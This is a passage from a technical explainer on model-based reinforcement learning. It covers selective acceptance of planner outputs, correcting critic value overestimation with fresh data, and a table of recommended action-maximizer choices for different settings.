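where $\bar G$ is an average predicted return and $s_{\text{actor}}$ is the standard deviation of the actor's four results. If the actor's sequence averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5, the plan must average more than 13. The fresh simulations matter because a plan can win the search through lucky random draws. They can't remove errors that the model or critic repeats in every simulation.

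SDI uses planning only to collect data, and the actor acts alone in evaluation. On three precise manipulation tasks, SDI succeeded in 53% of attempts on average, compared with 32% when the agent followed every plan. Most of the gain came from an assembly task, where success rose from 29% to 75%. On a task of inserting an object by hand, following every plan did slightly better, 53% against 49%. Tran and Yu compared the two approaches from identical simulator states and report that selective acceptance recovered from more of the actor's failures and preserved more of its successes. Selective acceptance saves no computation, because the agent must finish a search before it can reject the plan.

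### More fresh data

New data corrects the critic without making it more pessimistic. In *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025), agents that collected no new data of their own kept large value errors throughout training, though the errors seemed to harm one such agent less on a four-legged running task. *Dream-MPC* (2026) suggests that planning with many random samples during training partly corrects value errors, because it explores actions that the critic undervalues or has rarely been trained on.

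Collecting new data takes time on the real system and sometimes damages it. The data must also include the actions whose values are in doubt. TD-MPC2 collects new data throughout training and still overestimates values, because its planner rarely tries the actions the actor would choose. Letting the actor control some episodes would address this more directly than collecting more data with the planner. This recommendation follows from the argument about mismatch, not from a test of TD-MPC2.

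### Choosing a maximizer

The guide below gives starting points. Where it cites evidence, the experiments cover mostly simulated robots.

| Situation | Starting point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One to three action dimensions, new data arriving | Thorough search | Weak evidence: exact search had the best average in all six of CAQL's settings of this kind, mostly by small margins |
| Six or more dimensions, new data arriving | A trained actor or learned proposals; if a planner is added, more pessimism or an actor kept close to it | Evidence from AQL, MRS.Q and TD-M(PC)², though no remedy won on every benchmark |
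| Fixed dataset | Candidates from a model of the data, about ten at first | Evidence for the restriction; judgment for the number, since EMaQ's best $N$ ranged from 8 to 128 |
| Only milliseconds per decision | A network trained to imitate a search | Evidence from guided networks and BMPC |
| Time to spare per decision | More search only while the return in the frozen-critic test keeps rising | Judgment |
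| No simulator to reset | A few strengths compared over whole episodes, weakest first | Judgment |

If several rows apply, the data regime should come first, because an agent with a fixed dataset gets no feedback when its maximizer chooses badly. For an agent that already overestimates, it makes sense to constrain the actor first, then add critics, and only then collect more interaction with the real system, because each step typically takes more resources than the one before. Both recommendations are judgments too.
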